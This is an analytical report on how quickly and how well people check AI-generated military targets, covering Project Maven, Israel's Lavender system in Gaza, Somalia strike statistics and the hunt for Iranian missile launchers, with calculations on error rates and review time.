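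The rate of strikes in Iran suggests that staff could have had more time to review each target. US forces hit over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours but 300 to 500 a day after three weeks, according to CSIS figures reported in *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026). A staff that can process 5,000 targets a day could spend ten times as long on each if it had to process only 500. Some of that capacity may go to targets that staff reject, and urgent targets arrive in bursts. Even so, saving a few more seconds on each review gains very little when aircraft and weapons limit the number of strikes.

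### How often the detector is right

Defense One's December 2021 article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* described an experimental US Air Force target-recognition program. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, said the program had been trained on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. When testers gave it data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly above, it was right perhaps 25% of the time, though its own estimate was 90%.

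The gap between those two numbers matters more to a reviewer than the low score. Suppose both percentages are the share of detections that are correct, and a reviewer gets 80 detections an hour. Eight of them would be false at 90%, and 60 at 25%. A reviewer who catches nine out of ten false detections would let through about one an hour at 90% and six at 25%. And if the screen shows 90%, the reviewer has little reason to check carefully enough to catch that many.

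This was not a test of Maven, but Maven's early models had similar trouble in unfamiliar places. According to the review of Manson's book, models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, the algorithms had difficulty with snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Training one algorithm could take 10,000 accurately labelled images. In 2021–22, the project cut more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

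According to Manson's 2024 Bloomberg report, soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because snow obscures the tank for both and the soldier usually sees the software's label first. If the mistakes were independent, both would misidentify the same tank about 6% of the time (0.40 × 0.16), so together they could in principle do much better than either alone.

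These figures are old for this field, and the Pentagon has not published a current accuracy rate. CSIS says that by all accounts the platform has improved dramatically since the 2023–24 exercises. However, a 2026 paper from West Point's Modern War Institute still says that algorithms can identify objects on a larger scale than people can, but not necessarily more accurately. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, warn that image classifiers can still report wrong answers with high confidence, and that users generally lack tools to detect this.

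In a test from November 2026, Vals AI, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI, studied general-purpose models instead of specialised detectors. It asked 14 models to mark military targets in simulated and real images of war. Some repeatedly marked ambulances and medics treating the wounded, according to Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*. The real images included satellite pictures from 2024 and 2025 of a primary school beside a military compound in Minab, Iran. A missile destroyed the school in February 2026. In ordinary trials, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target 69% of the time, although one picture showed children in a playground.

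Anthropic called such results unacceptable and repeated that current systems are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The researchers used commercial models, not the versions companies supply to armed forces, and did not set out to measure accuracy in combat, so the 69% can't be treated as Maven's error rate. It is still a reason not to use a language model to check a detector's boxes, at least until someone has tested that combination on buildings like this one.

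### Rigour and "accept, accept, accept"

CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality" because the platform lets people validate the AI's labels, a review it describes as quick and straightforward. During the Iran war, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, similarly said that people would always decide what to shoot while AI turned hours or days of work into seconds.

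Manson describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first but was later won over. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets came up, with little idea why the machine had flagged them. She argues that the process has become so fast that people are losing the ability to cross-check.

Both accounts can be true, because an analyst can use the same screen to compare three sensors in ten seconds or to accept a label in one second. CSIS has shown that the platform has a place for human review, but not that the review is rigorous. One man's clicking doesn't show that the review is careless either, since most of the boxes he saw may have been right. Nobody has published how many wrong boxes he accepted.

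Users showed at least one sign of resisting the software. When operators in the Scarlet Dragon exercises noticed that algorithms had become less accurate, they switched them off, which Probasco calls "justified skepticism". On another occasion, soldiers saw performance drop in changing weather and got the developers to improve it. However, these users had seen the software fail often enough to recognize failure, and they had its engineers sitting beside them.

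Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco support wider use of such software, which makes their list of its risks more persuasive. They warn that users may double-check less because they assume the system "already cross-checks everything", and that commanders who see it move information in seconds may underestimate the time and people that difficult judgements still need. According to a Bloomberg report cited in Banner & Backbone's *Palantalk*, officials who took part in an unreleased Pentagon review of the Minab strike blamed overreliance on Maven, among other things. Palantir's chief technology officer has called the Bloomberg report inaccurate.

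Faster planning could also improve the check. Staff currently lock the target list for a day's air missions 36 hours in advance, because a late addition can disrupt the schedule for every other aircraft. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think software could reschedule missions quickly enough to make late changes practical. If so, planners could also drop a barracks from the list when a photograph taken that morning shows the army has moved out. The check would then use newer information without requiring the reviewer to work faster.

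### Somalia before and after Maven

According to an extract from Manson's book in Breaking Defense (2026), supporters of military AI say its precision will reduce civilian deaths, while critics say it has already caused some. In an investigation dated 18 November 2026, Shabibi tried to test the supporters' claim in Somalia, where the United States has long fought the insurgent group al-Shabaab. Maven arrived at an airbase there in December 2017, and its models had first been trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country.

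The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so Shabibi compared all alleged US strikes in the two years before Maven's arrival with those in the two years after. The figures appear in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) and come from Airwars, which collects reports of civilian harm.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
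| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The last row, a simple division, shows that most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If each strike had remained as deadly as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 came from a higher toll per strike.

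The rise from 1 in 7 strikes (roughly 9 of 64) to 1 in 5 (roughly 31 of 153) may be due to chance. A difference that large would appear about one time in four even if nothing had changed.

Three changes besides the software could each have produced more strikes and more deaths without Maven. President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017. The Intercept (2020) explained that this removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not hurt civilians. The military also moved approval of strikes further down the chain of command and used more private contractors. Shabibi acknowledges these changes and concedes that secrecy makes it nearly impossible to isolate AI's role in a large enough sample.

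The records also have problems. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* says that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, so the source of the data changed about halfway through the "after" period. That page also gave a minimum of 91 civilian deaths for the whole campaign since 2007, counting only incidents that US forces had confirmed or for which Airwars rated the reporting as fair. The study counts 104 deaths across its two periods, which cover only four years. Either the study includes weaker reports, in which case some of the increase may come from less certain claims, or Airwars has revised its records.

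US Africa Command gave a very different count in 2019, saying that more than 100 strikes since 2017 had killed no civilians, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*. Amnesty International said that five of those strikes had killed 14. The command had surveillance footage and intercepted signals that outsiders lacked, but the Kabul strike showed that a military can watch a target for hours and still misidentify the people it kills.

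Palantir responded to the 2026 study by calling its technology critical to protecting civilians in war, but did not address the Somalia figures. The article contains no reply from the Pentagon.

Shabibi's narrower conclusion, that these figures contain no evidence that Maven reduced harm, is sound, but they are also poor evidence that it increased harm. In 2017, Maven was mostly a tool for finding objects in video. Manson reports that its first models correctly detected fewer than 30% of objects in new terrain under uncertain conditions, and at times fewer than 10%. We don't know whether those detection rates applied in Somalia, or how long anyone there spent checking a detection.

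It would be better to start in March 2017, after Trump had loosened the rules, and compare the nine months before Maven arrived with the months that followed, because the rules would be roughly the same in both periods. Nine months may contain too few strikes for a clear answer. The Pentagon could make a still better comparison, because it can find out which strikes began with one of Maven's yellow boxes.

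## Lavender in Gaza and the reported twenty-second check

Maven's yellow boxes mark objects visible on camera. Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in the war in Gaza that began in October 2023, reportedly picked out people by estimating how likely each was to belong to an armed group. A picture rarely shows whether a man belongs to Hamas, so an analyst checking a name needs other evidence and time to read it. The best-known claim about Lavender is that an officer spent about 20 seconds on each name.

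The claim comes from *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation that the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published on 3 April 2024. Yuval Abraham interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked first-hand with AI-generated targets.

### Scores for people, proposals for buildings

According to these officers, Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. Dwoskin's (2024) Washington Post investigation, *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*, lists factors that could raise a score, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changing address and phone number, and being named in Hamas files.

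*“Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system”* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026), an interview about their research on Lavender and the law of war, describes Lavender's method as positive-unlabelled learning. The developers start with confirmed examples of militants, and the software ranks everyone else by how closely their data resemble those examples. A high score therefore means that someone's data resemble a militant's, so a militant's cousin or a police officer may also score highly.

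People then set a threshold, and anyone who scores above it becomes a potential target. Abraham's sources said that Lavender marked 37,000 people at its peak. Another program, called "Where's Daddy?", tracked people on the list and alerted officers when those people entered their family homes.

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other physical objects rather than people. Aviv Kohavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza, and that Gospel generated 100 a day. Gospel and Lavender are not entirely separate, because Dwoskin reports that Gospel also drew on estimates from other algorithms. But an analyst checking a suspected rocket store has to find out what is in a building, while one checking a name from Lavender has to find out what a person does.

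### What the officer checked

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found that about 90% were correct. Abraham's sources said the army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence behind each name.

A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that for alleged junior militants, he checked only that the target was a man, since the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women. He could do this by listening to a voice. "I would invest 20 seconds for each target at this stage," he said, adding that he did dozens a day. The 20 seconds covered only confirming who the target was, and a strike still required an examination of the expected harm to civilians.

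B. said he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. Another officer argued that only senior commanders were worth an analyst's time, and that in war the machine's margin of error had to be accepted for the rest. Both men defended the use of the system, so they had little reason to make their own checks sound more careless than they were, which makes the account more credible. A source who had worked with Lavender's data science team was more critical, because the team had counted civil defence workers as "Hamas operatives" in the training data.

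If the staff who checked the sample behind the 90% figure used an equally loose definition, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct result.

The 90% figure also applies only to the threshold at which they took the sample. For 90% of its 37,000 names to be right, Lavender could wrongly mark only 3,700 of the nearly 2.27 million residents who were not militants, or about one in 600. If a lower threshold doubled that rate to one in 300 without finding any more militants, about 18% of the names would be wrong. B. said that officers did lower the threshold on days when they ran out of targets, and that the software then began to mark police officers and civil defence staff.

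### The military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. In April 2024, it told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. According to *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024, last updated October 2026), a trained analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The document also says that nobody may rely solely on a person's inclusion in Lavender.

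The denial that Lavender predicts anything is hard to accept. Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military data science centre described finding "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, though he did not name the system. Three people familiar with the technology told The Washington Post that Lavender scored people.

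The rest of the reply describes what the rules require, while B. was describing what he did. The rules require an independent examination but set no published minimum time for it, and an officer could count listening to a voice as an examination. The IDF is best placed to settle the matter because, if it kept such records, it could publish how long analysts spent on each name and how many they rejected.

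### Three minutes, five hours or twenty seconds

Dwoskin, who interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the Israeli systems, describes a target centre with about 300 soldiers working around the clock, many of whom had to vet recommendations from Gospel and Lavender. Vetting could take from three minutes to five hours. The shortest of these checks is nine times as long as B.'s twenty seconds.

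Kahn and colleagues, whose experiment with West Point cadets appears above, cite this investigation in a footnote that calls the early reports of decisions within seconds "likely incorrect". They believe the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that human commanders accepted. They say the wider controversy is outside their paper's scope.

They are probably right that confidence levels mattered more than the number of seconds, but their source gives much less support for what they say about the seconds. The Washington Post also reports that the military had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction and cut this to one at the start of the war. One soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division attacked people with no corroboration. Another person said the problem was that "they sometimes cut all the work" and that at certain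 times the only requirement was that the target be male, which is the check B. described.

The two investigations are consistent if practice varied. B. was describing checks on alleged junior militants after the army had approved the lists, while the range of three minutes to five hours covers buildings as well as people, presumably including more senior people. Twenty seconds is therefore credible as one officer's usual time for one kind of target, but it is poor evidence of an average for the whole military.

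Later accounts have often generalized the 20-second figure. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* attributes it to "intelligence officers" in the plural. Rehak calls 20 seconds the maximum that supervisors spent on each target, although he and Woodcock say they relied on journalism, including Abraham's. Sylvia (2025), in *The Israeli Military’s Use of AI in Gaza*, more cautiously cites media reports of a check lasting under a minute and notes that the IDF has given outsiders no access to its systems. None of these accounts provides a new witness for the 20-second figure.

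In September 2026 Abraham returned to the subject with *NAZA*, a documentary made with the film-maker Rachel Szor and named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Its testimony from 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, adds detail about how the targeting worked. Reuters' *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film*, for example, recounts officers' claims that hearing "daddy's home" on a child's phone was enough to trigger a strike. But The New Indian Express' *Oscar-winning Israeli filmmakers' documentary on Gaza war premieres at Venice Film Festival* says the film builds on reporting from 2023 to 2025, so it is not fully independent confirmation of the earlier claims.

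The IDF published a ten-page response to the film. In it, the IDF argued that the interviewees mostly knew only the early intelligence stages of a longer process, as Fabian reports in *‘Distorted, misleading, and disingenuous’*. An Israeli military source said in JNS's *‘No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm’* that in the later stages planners, legal advisers and a commander all consider a strike, and that new information can still stop it after approval.

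This is a reasonable objection to any claim about how many of Lavender's names led to strikes, because an analyst might never learn that a lawyer had stopped a strike. It is a weaker defence of the identity check, because a lawyer can judge whether the expected harm to a family is excessive but will struggle to discover from a finished file that the man in the house has someone else's phone. A former senior military official told The Washington Post that reports to senior leaders did not indicate whether a finding came from a human analyst or an AI system. Commanders who received such reports could not tell which findings most needed a second look.

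### Why there was so little time

Analysts could have spent days investigating whether a man belonged to Hamas before putting his name into "Where's Daddy?", the tracking program used to catch him at home. A missile launcher may drive away within minutes of firing, but his family home would not move, and although he might come and go, his membership did not depend on where he was that night. B. recalled that the air force would come at 5 a.m. and bomb all the houses his team had marked, which is closer to following a schedule than to pursuing a moving target.

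The number of names was a more serious limit. Before the war, the military reserved strikes on private homes for senior operatives, and an officer had to cross-check the evidence against each one. After Hamas killed around 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023, the military made every member of the group's armed wing a target regardless of rank. The list grew from a few dozen people to tens of thousands.

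The table shows the staff-hours needed to check the names at three speeds. The last column assumes 100 reviewers each working ten hours a day.

| Time per name | Staff-hours for 1,000 names | Staff-hours for 37,000 names | Days for 100 reviewers to check 37,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 206 | 0.2 |
| 10 minutes | 167 | 6,167 | 6.2 |
| 2 hours | 2,000 | 74,000 | 74 |

Spending two hours on every name would have been a heavy burden, but a third of the target centre's soldiers could have spent ten minutes on each name and finished in less than a week. B.'s workload also suggests that ten-minute checks were feasible. If his "dozens" meant 60 names a day, he spent 20 minutes a day checking them, at 20 seconds each. At ten minutes each, the checks would have filled a ten-hour shift, which is demanding but possible for someone with no other duties.

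The military also didn't need to check all the names at once, only those it was about to strike. On 2 November 2023 it announced that Gospel had helped it hit 12,000 targets, or about 440 a day. At two hours per check, about 90 people working ten-hour shifts could have checked them all. If they had rejected half of the candidates, they would have had twice as many to check, which would have taken about 180 people. The centre's 300 soldiers had other work too, and not all of them could judge an intercepted call in Arabic. But the military was partly responsible for that shortage, because Unit 8200, its signals intelligence unit, had cut Arabic specialists before the war while hiring engineers.

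Analysts had too many names to give each one the old, lengthy investigation, but checks were as short as 20 seconds because of a decision that junior militants were not worth more time. B. said that his superiors shouted at officers to bring more targets, and another source added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests that automation bias and fatigue probably shortened reviews as well.

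Neustein defends the speed in *On the AI-Driven Targeting System in Gaza*. She argues that Israel had to weaken Hamas quickly because Hamas held more than 240 hostages and the United States and European allies were pressing for a short war, so Israel could not spend months vetting people as American forces had in Afghanistan. These are serious reasons for a fast campaign, and a fighter the army leaves alone may kill soldiers the next day. But they are much weaker reasons for lowering the threshold on days with few targets, because the names this added were the ones least likely to be fighters.

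David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, made a similar point about responsibility to The National (2024). He urged caution about the reports because outsiders had no access to the system, and said that if things were going wrong, it was because people had set the wrong rules.

One part of the check was urgent. Before the bomb fell, someone had to confirm that the man was still at home, and an alert from earlier in the night could not show that. Abraham's sources said that officers sometimes failed to verify this in real time and bombed houses when the target was not inside. Abraham and Szor (2026), in *‘NAZA’*, say that this happened in many cases. A longer study of the man's file would not have helped, because the officers needed current information about where he was.

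### A check that tests only one thing

Listening for a man's voice can remove a wrong name only if the person is a woman. If *e* is the share of names that are wrong and *f* is the share of those wrong names that belong to women, then a perfect check of this kind leaves an error rate of

$$e' = \frac{e(1-f)}{1-ef}$$

Suppose 100 of 1,000 names are wrong. If half of the 100 are women, the check removes 50 names and the error rate falls from 10% to 5.3%. If only ten are women, it falls to 9.1%. Both results would be the same if the officer listened for two hours instead of 20 seconds.

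Women probably made up a small share of the people Lavender marked. B. said that most of its mistakes occurred when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, an older brother or another man. Checking that the target was male would not catch these mistakes, though it would have worked if he had given the phone to his wife.

Some soldiers had a better way to catch this error. Dwoskin reports that the military used facial recognition to compare real-time photographs of people in their homes with pictures of Hamas members in Lavender's database. The matches seemed accurate, but some soldiers worried that nobody was confirming that the people were still active members. The table lists the errors each check could plausibly catch.

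| Why the name is wrong | Voice is male | Face matches the database | Recent evidence of what he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| His brother, a militant, gave him the phone | No | Yes | Yes |
| He is a police officer with similar contacts | No | No, if he is in the database | Yes |
| He has left Hamas | No | No | Yes |

The check in the last column takes the most time, and the rule requiring two pieces of human-derived intelligence was meant to provide roughly that check. As a hypothetical example, if each piece wrongly supported 20% of false names and the two pieces were independent, requiring both would let through four of 100 false names, and requiring only one would let through 20. Requiring neither would let through all 100, except any women.

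## The hunt for Iran's missile launchers in 2025 and 2026

People have much less time to check a missile launcher than they had to check a name on Lavender's list. Israel hunted Iran's launchers in the 12-day war of June 2025, and again alongside the United States in the war that began on 28 February 2026. Missile launchers had eluded the coalition's aircraft in 1991, but in these wars armed drones were often nearby before a launcher appeared.

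In June 2025, drones flew 70% of the Israeli air force's flight hours, according to The Jerusalem Post, and attacked about 500 targets, according to CTech. RUSI's *Operation Rising Lion* describes a covert Israeli operation inside Iran that also hit launchers before they could join the retaliation. Israel Hayom (2025) reported that aircraft had destroyed more than 20 missiles in one evening "moments before their intended launch". A few days later, the IDF's *The IAF Struck Ready-To-Fire Launchers and an Iranian Military Cell* (2025) reported that one aircraft had found and destroyed three launchers that were ready to fire. Both accounts come from the Israeli side, which has an obvious interest in describing a launcher as about to fire.

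### From the tunnel to the launch

*The hunt for Iran's ballistic missile crews*, a Financial Times article carried by The Irish Times about a week into the 2026 war, gives the most detailed public timeline. Its times are estimates from outside analysts, not figures from Iranian crews or the people hunting them.

Before leaving its base, a crew of perhaps five to ten soldiers works through a checklist that can take as little as an hour. They load the missile and enter data on the weather, their position and the rotation of the Earth. The base is often a tunnel deep in a mountain, where drones cannot see these preparations.

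The crew can set up, raise and fire the missile in as little as ten minutes at a site they have prepared and trained on. At a roadside or in a field, they also have to steady the truck with hydraulic arms and do extra calculations, which can add up to 30 minutes. They then move away from the launcher and press the button, and the missile lifts off 15 to 20 seconds later. Satellites quickly detect the heat and pass the coordinates to drones and jets over Iran, or to US missile units in the Gulf, while the crew rushes to pack up and hide a vehicle that may be 20 metres long.

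Launch time depends heavily on the type of fuel. A crew can fire a solid-fuelled missile within minutes of reaching the site, but filling a liquid-fuelled one takes "several dozen minutes" in the open, according to Ynet's *Game-changer partnership*. Most of Iran's easier-to-build missiles use liquid fuel, so the ten-minute figure can apply to them only if crews fuel them before leaving cover.

### How much time was left for checking

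The time budget from the start of the report, *C* = *W* − (*D* + *R* + *S* + *F*), gives a different result at each point in this sequence. The table uses three invented numbers: three minutes for detection, relay, weapon selection and flight combined when an armed drone is nearby, five minutes for the drive from the tunnel to the launch site, and ten minutes for the crew to reach a hiding place after firing. The other numbers come from the timeline above. The last column uses the 50 minutes that passed in 1991 between a ground team identifying a target and the bombs arriving.

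| When the drone first sees the launcher | Minutes until it fires or hides | Left for checking with a drone nearby | Left with the 1991 delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the tunnel for a prepared site | 15 | 12 | −35 |
| Arriving at a prepared site | 10 | 7 | −40 |
| Arriving at an improvised site | 40 | 37 | −10 |
| Starting the countdown | 0.3 | −2.7 | −49.7 |
| Fleeing after the launch | 10 | 7 | −40 |

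A negative number means the weapon arrives too late even if nobody checks anything. With the 1991 delay, every number in the column is negative. With the drone, most are positive, mainly because the relay is short and the aircraft doesn't have to fly in from a patrol area 15 or 20 minutes away.

The countdown is the exception. If the drone's weapon takes a minute to arrive, a crew that releases it when the countdown begins will hit the launcher at least 40 seconds after the missile has launched. Preventing the launch requires a decision while the launcher is still setting up.

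The three minutes apply only where a drone is already in range. Ynet's *Iran downs Israeli drones as fighter jets maneuver to evade air defenses* describes drones patrolling above launch sites that intelligence had already identified, and says Iran placed anti-aircraft missiles near those sites and shot down several drones. Where no drone was in range, the staff had to send one or find another weapon, and they again faced the problem of a growing search area.

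Even so, drones made that problem much smaller. If a Scud launcher drives half a mile a minute, as Pentagon officials assumed, a camera that reaches the launch point after one minute has to search about 0.8 square miles, compared with about 79 square miles after ten minutes.

### How identification improved

At each of the three moments, the people watching have different evidence of what the truck is.

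When a truck comes out of a known missile tunnel, its location is already strong evidence that it is a launcher. The imaginary detector from the 1991 example flagged 90% of launchers and 5% of other large vehicles. If half of the large vehicles leaving a tunnel are launchers, about 95% of the same detector's cues there will be right, compared with 15% in the Iraqi desert, because launchers make up a larger share of the vehicles. The other 5% of cues would mostly be supply trucks or construction machines serving the missile base, but some of their drivers may be civilians.

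Israel and the United States may have tried to make more launchers appear in such places. They collapsed some entrances to missile bases, and the Financial Times saw signs that they wanted to force crews to use the few entrances they could keep under watch. This is the newspaper's inference, and the article quotes neither government confirming it. If the inference is right, the tactic improved the check without making it take longer.

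At the launch site, the crew raises the missile. A tanker can't do that, so there is much less risk of mistaking one for a launcher, the error that probably killed drivers on the road to Jordan in 1991. A dummy with a raised missile could still fool a camera.

A launch leaves very little doubt that the vehicle is a missile launcher. A drone, unlike the patrols of 1991, may already be watching the launcher when it fires. If the drone then follows the launcher to its hiding place without losing sight of it, the staff do not need to identify it again. They still have to check who is nearby, because a launcher may fire from an empty field and then hide under a bridge or in a barn, where an estimate of civilian harm made for the field no longer applies.

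### Launchers that look like lorries

Trucks on the open road were much harder targets. Ynet reports that Iran mounted many of its Shahab and Emad missiles on trucks that look like ordinary container lorries when closed. At the launch site, the container opens and the missile rises out of it. An Israeli drone operator, Major G., told JNS that hunting launchers was one of his unit's main missions. JNS also reports that Iran disguised some launchers as civilian trucks.

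According to Ynet, these trucks "cannot be bombed" while they travel on highways in daylight among other traffic. Analysts used artificial intelligence to help identify them by their structure, and studied where they came from and how they moved. Ynet also says that satellites could follow them "down to the level of license plates". I would treat that claim with caution because license plates are mounted upright, which makes them hard to read from above.

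Structure alone would be a poor reason to strike. If one in 10,000 container trucks hid a missile, the same detector would be right about once in 560 cues. At night, when most trucks are off the road, the share might rise to one in 1,000, and the detector would be right about once in 56 cues. Iranian crews seem to have understood that they would stand out more at night, since Ynet gives that risk as one reason for the small number of night launches.

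Tracing a truck back to its origin helps much more. If earlier images show that it left a missile base that morning, the odds are about as good as at the tunnel mouth. But this works only if analysts have followed the right truck through every junction and car park since then, the same tracking problem as in the first section's example of trucks in a wood. They can do this work over hours, before the truck reaches a launch site, so they can have much longer to check it than the short time between its arrival and its launch.

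### What is known about human approval

Fox News' *Inside the Israeli drone unit taking on Iran and Hezbollah* describes a drone crew made up of a commander, a pilot and an operator. Neither the squadron leader nor Major G. explained who had the authority to approve a strike on a launcher, how long approval took or how often it was refused.

The Financial Times wrote that drones overhead allowed commanders to order strikes "almost instantaneously", and Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, said that launchers were "being caught as they are emerging from the tunnels". If both descriptions are accurate, crews used far less than the 12 minutes in the first row of the table. This may have been reasonable, because a mountain tunnel is one of the easiest places to identify a launcher, few civilians are probably nearby, and crews would have risked losing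 the truck by following it. Striking a container lorry parked in a town that quickly would be much harder to defend.

US officials have said less about the checks than about the results. *Iranian ballistic missile launchers taken out in US strikes* (Hilotin, 2026) reports that Central Command released thermal footage of its strikes in March 2026 with the statement "When we find them, we're taking them out". Admiral Brad Cooper's assurance that people always decide what to shoot presumably covers launchers too, but it doesn't specify how long they spend on the decision.

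Outsiders may never learn how many of these strikes began with a cue from software. A US military spokesperson said of earlier air strikes that there was "no way of knowing" whether specific ones had used AI, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). If that is also true of the strikes in Iran, the military can't compare the error rates of cues from software and from people. It could have learned more from this campaign than from a laboratory experiment, because the launchers and trucks were real and each cue could come from either source.

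### Were any of the trucks innocent?

There appears to be no well-documented public case of Israel or the United States striking a civilian truck after mistaking it for a launcher in either war. This is weak evidence that it never happened. In 1991 the world learned about the tanker drivers and the decoys mostly after the war, from inspectors and official studies, and nobody has carried out a comparable survey in Iran. Videos of successful strikes come largely from the forces that carried out the strikes, which have little reason to publish their mistakes. It is also hard to tell what a burnt-out container truck was carrying without examining the wreck.

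Drone crews had many opportunities to mistake civilian equipment for military equipment. Launchers need trucks to bring them new missiles, and the Financial Times reports that launcher crews without the standard loading equipment could use requisitioned civilian cranes. Iran might also have turned construction vehicles into makeshift launchers, though Lair thought this would take too long to help. A drone crew that knows this has good reason to suspect a crane beside a barn, even though most such cranes are there for building work.

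Some launchers were close to civilians, since Central Command's footage shows strikes on launchers under bridges and trees and in urban areas. The launchers may well have been real, and a commander may lawfully attack one in a town if the expected harm to civilians isn't excessive. But thermal video of an explosion can't show whether anyone was in the next building, and neither Central Command's statement nor Hilotin's article gives casualties for these strikes.

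One method involved no check at all at the moment of attack. *Square Peg in a Round Hole*, an essay on air power by secretaryrofdefenserock, cites an investigation by the research group Bellingcat that documented extensive US mining of roads leading out of suspected missile bases. Planners can choose the road carefully, but a mine laid there will go off under a fuel tanker just as it would under a launcher. The great military advantage of mines is that they need no drone overhead and no three-minute chain. A civilian driver's only protection is how well planners chose the road, possibly days earlier.

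### More than 300 destroyed, or three-quarters intact?

In early March 2026, Israel claimed to have destroyed more than 300 launchers. Two months later, The Washington Post reported that Iran still had about 75% of its pre-war mobile launchers. These figures appear to conflict, possibly because they count different things.

Israel said in March that it had "destroyed or disabled" around 60% of an estimated 470 launchers, or about 282, according to QOSHE's *US intelligence said to assess around half of Iran’s missile launchers still*, a repost of a Times of Israel article. On 12 March the IDF raised its estimate to two-thirds, or about 313, while two Western estimates stayed at 60%. Bloomberg's *Iran’s Missile Launcher Arsenal Holds Steady Despite Strikes* (2026) interpreted the small change after another week of bombing as a sign of how hard the remaining launchers were to find.

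In early April, US intelligence assessed that roughly half of Iran's missile launchers were still intact, Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues reported for CNN in *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*. That estimate may have included launchers that were buried underground but not destroyed. Israeli officials, who did not count buried launchers, estimated that 20–25% were operational. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, called CNN's report "completely wrong".

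The 75% figure appeared on 7 May, a month after the ceasefire, in an article reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *U.S. intelligence says Iran can outlast Trump’s Hormuz blockade for months* (2026). The article attributes the figure to an unnamed US official, though many people, including secretaryrofdefenserock, have since attributed it to the CIA. According to three people familiar with the CIA analysis, it found that Iran retained significant missile capabilities. Days later The New York Times reported a similar figure, about 70%, from classified assessments, in an article republished by the Oman Observer as *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026).

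The table applies each percentage to Israel's starting figure of 470.

| Estimate | Share left | Launchers left out of 470 | Buried launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, early March | 40% | 188 | Unclear |
| Israel, 12 March | 33% | 157 | Unclear |
| US intelligence, early April | About 50% | 235 | Perhaps included |
| Israel, early April | 20–25% | 94–118 | Left out |
| US official and assessments, May | 70–75% | 329–353 | Iran had reopened most sites |

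If Iran had 353 launchers in May, it had lost only about 118. In that case, at least 182 of the 300 launchers that Israel claimed had either returned to service or never been destroyed.

Burial could account for many of them. The Israeli and US counts in early April differed by 117 to 141 launchers, which would be the number buried if the two sides agreed on everything else. US commanders had limited stocks of bunker-busting bombs and wanted to keep some for a possible war in Asia, so they often sealed entrances instead of destroying what was inside. By May, US intelligence judged that Iran had regained access to about 90% of its underground missile storage and launch facilities. A launcher behind a collapsed entrance could have been out of action in March and back on the road in May without either count being wrong.

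That probably isn't the whole explanation, because the US estimate also rose from half in early April to at least 70% in May. If the April figure already included every buried launcher, digging them out could not have raised it, though repairs might have. Kyiv Post's *Iran Retains Thousands of Ballistic Missiles in Subterranean Hangers* relays a Wall Street Journal report from 11 April that Iran could repair or extract many of its launchers. But the official quoted in May described repairs to missiles and did not mention launchers.

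Double counting would have inflated the Israeli figure from the start. Secretaryrofdefenserock draws on the political scientist Daryl Press, who argued that pilots in the 1991 air war had trouble telling a freshly destroyed vehicle from a working one, so they struck it again and claimed it twice. Two air forces were hunting the same launchers, so both could also have claimed the same wreck. In Kosovo in 1999, NATO publicly claimed to have destroyed about a third of Serbia's armour, but its analysts later found fewer than 20 destroyed tanks.

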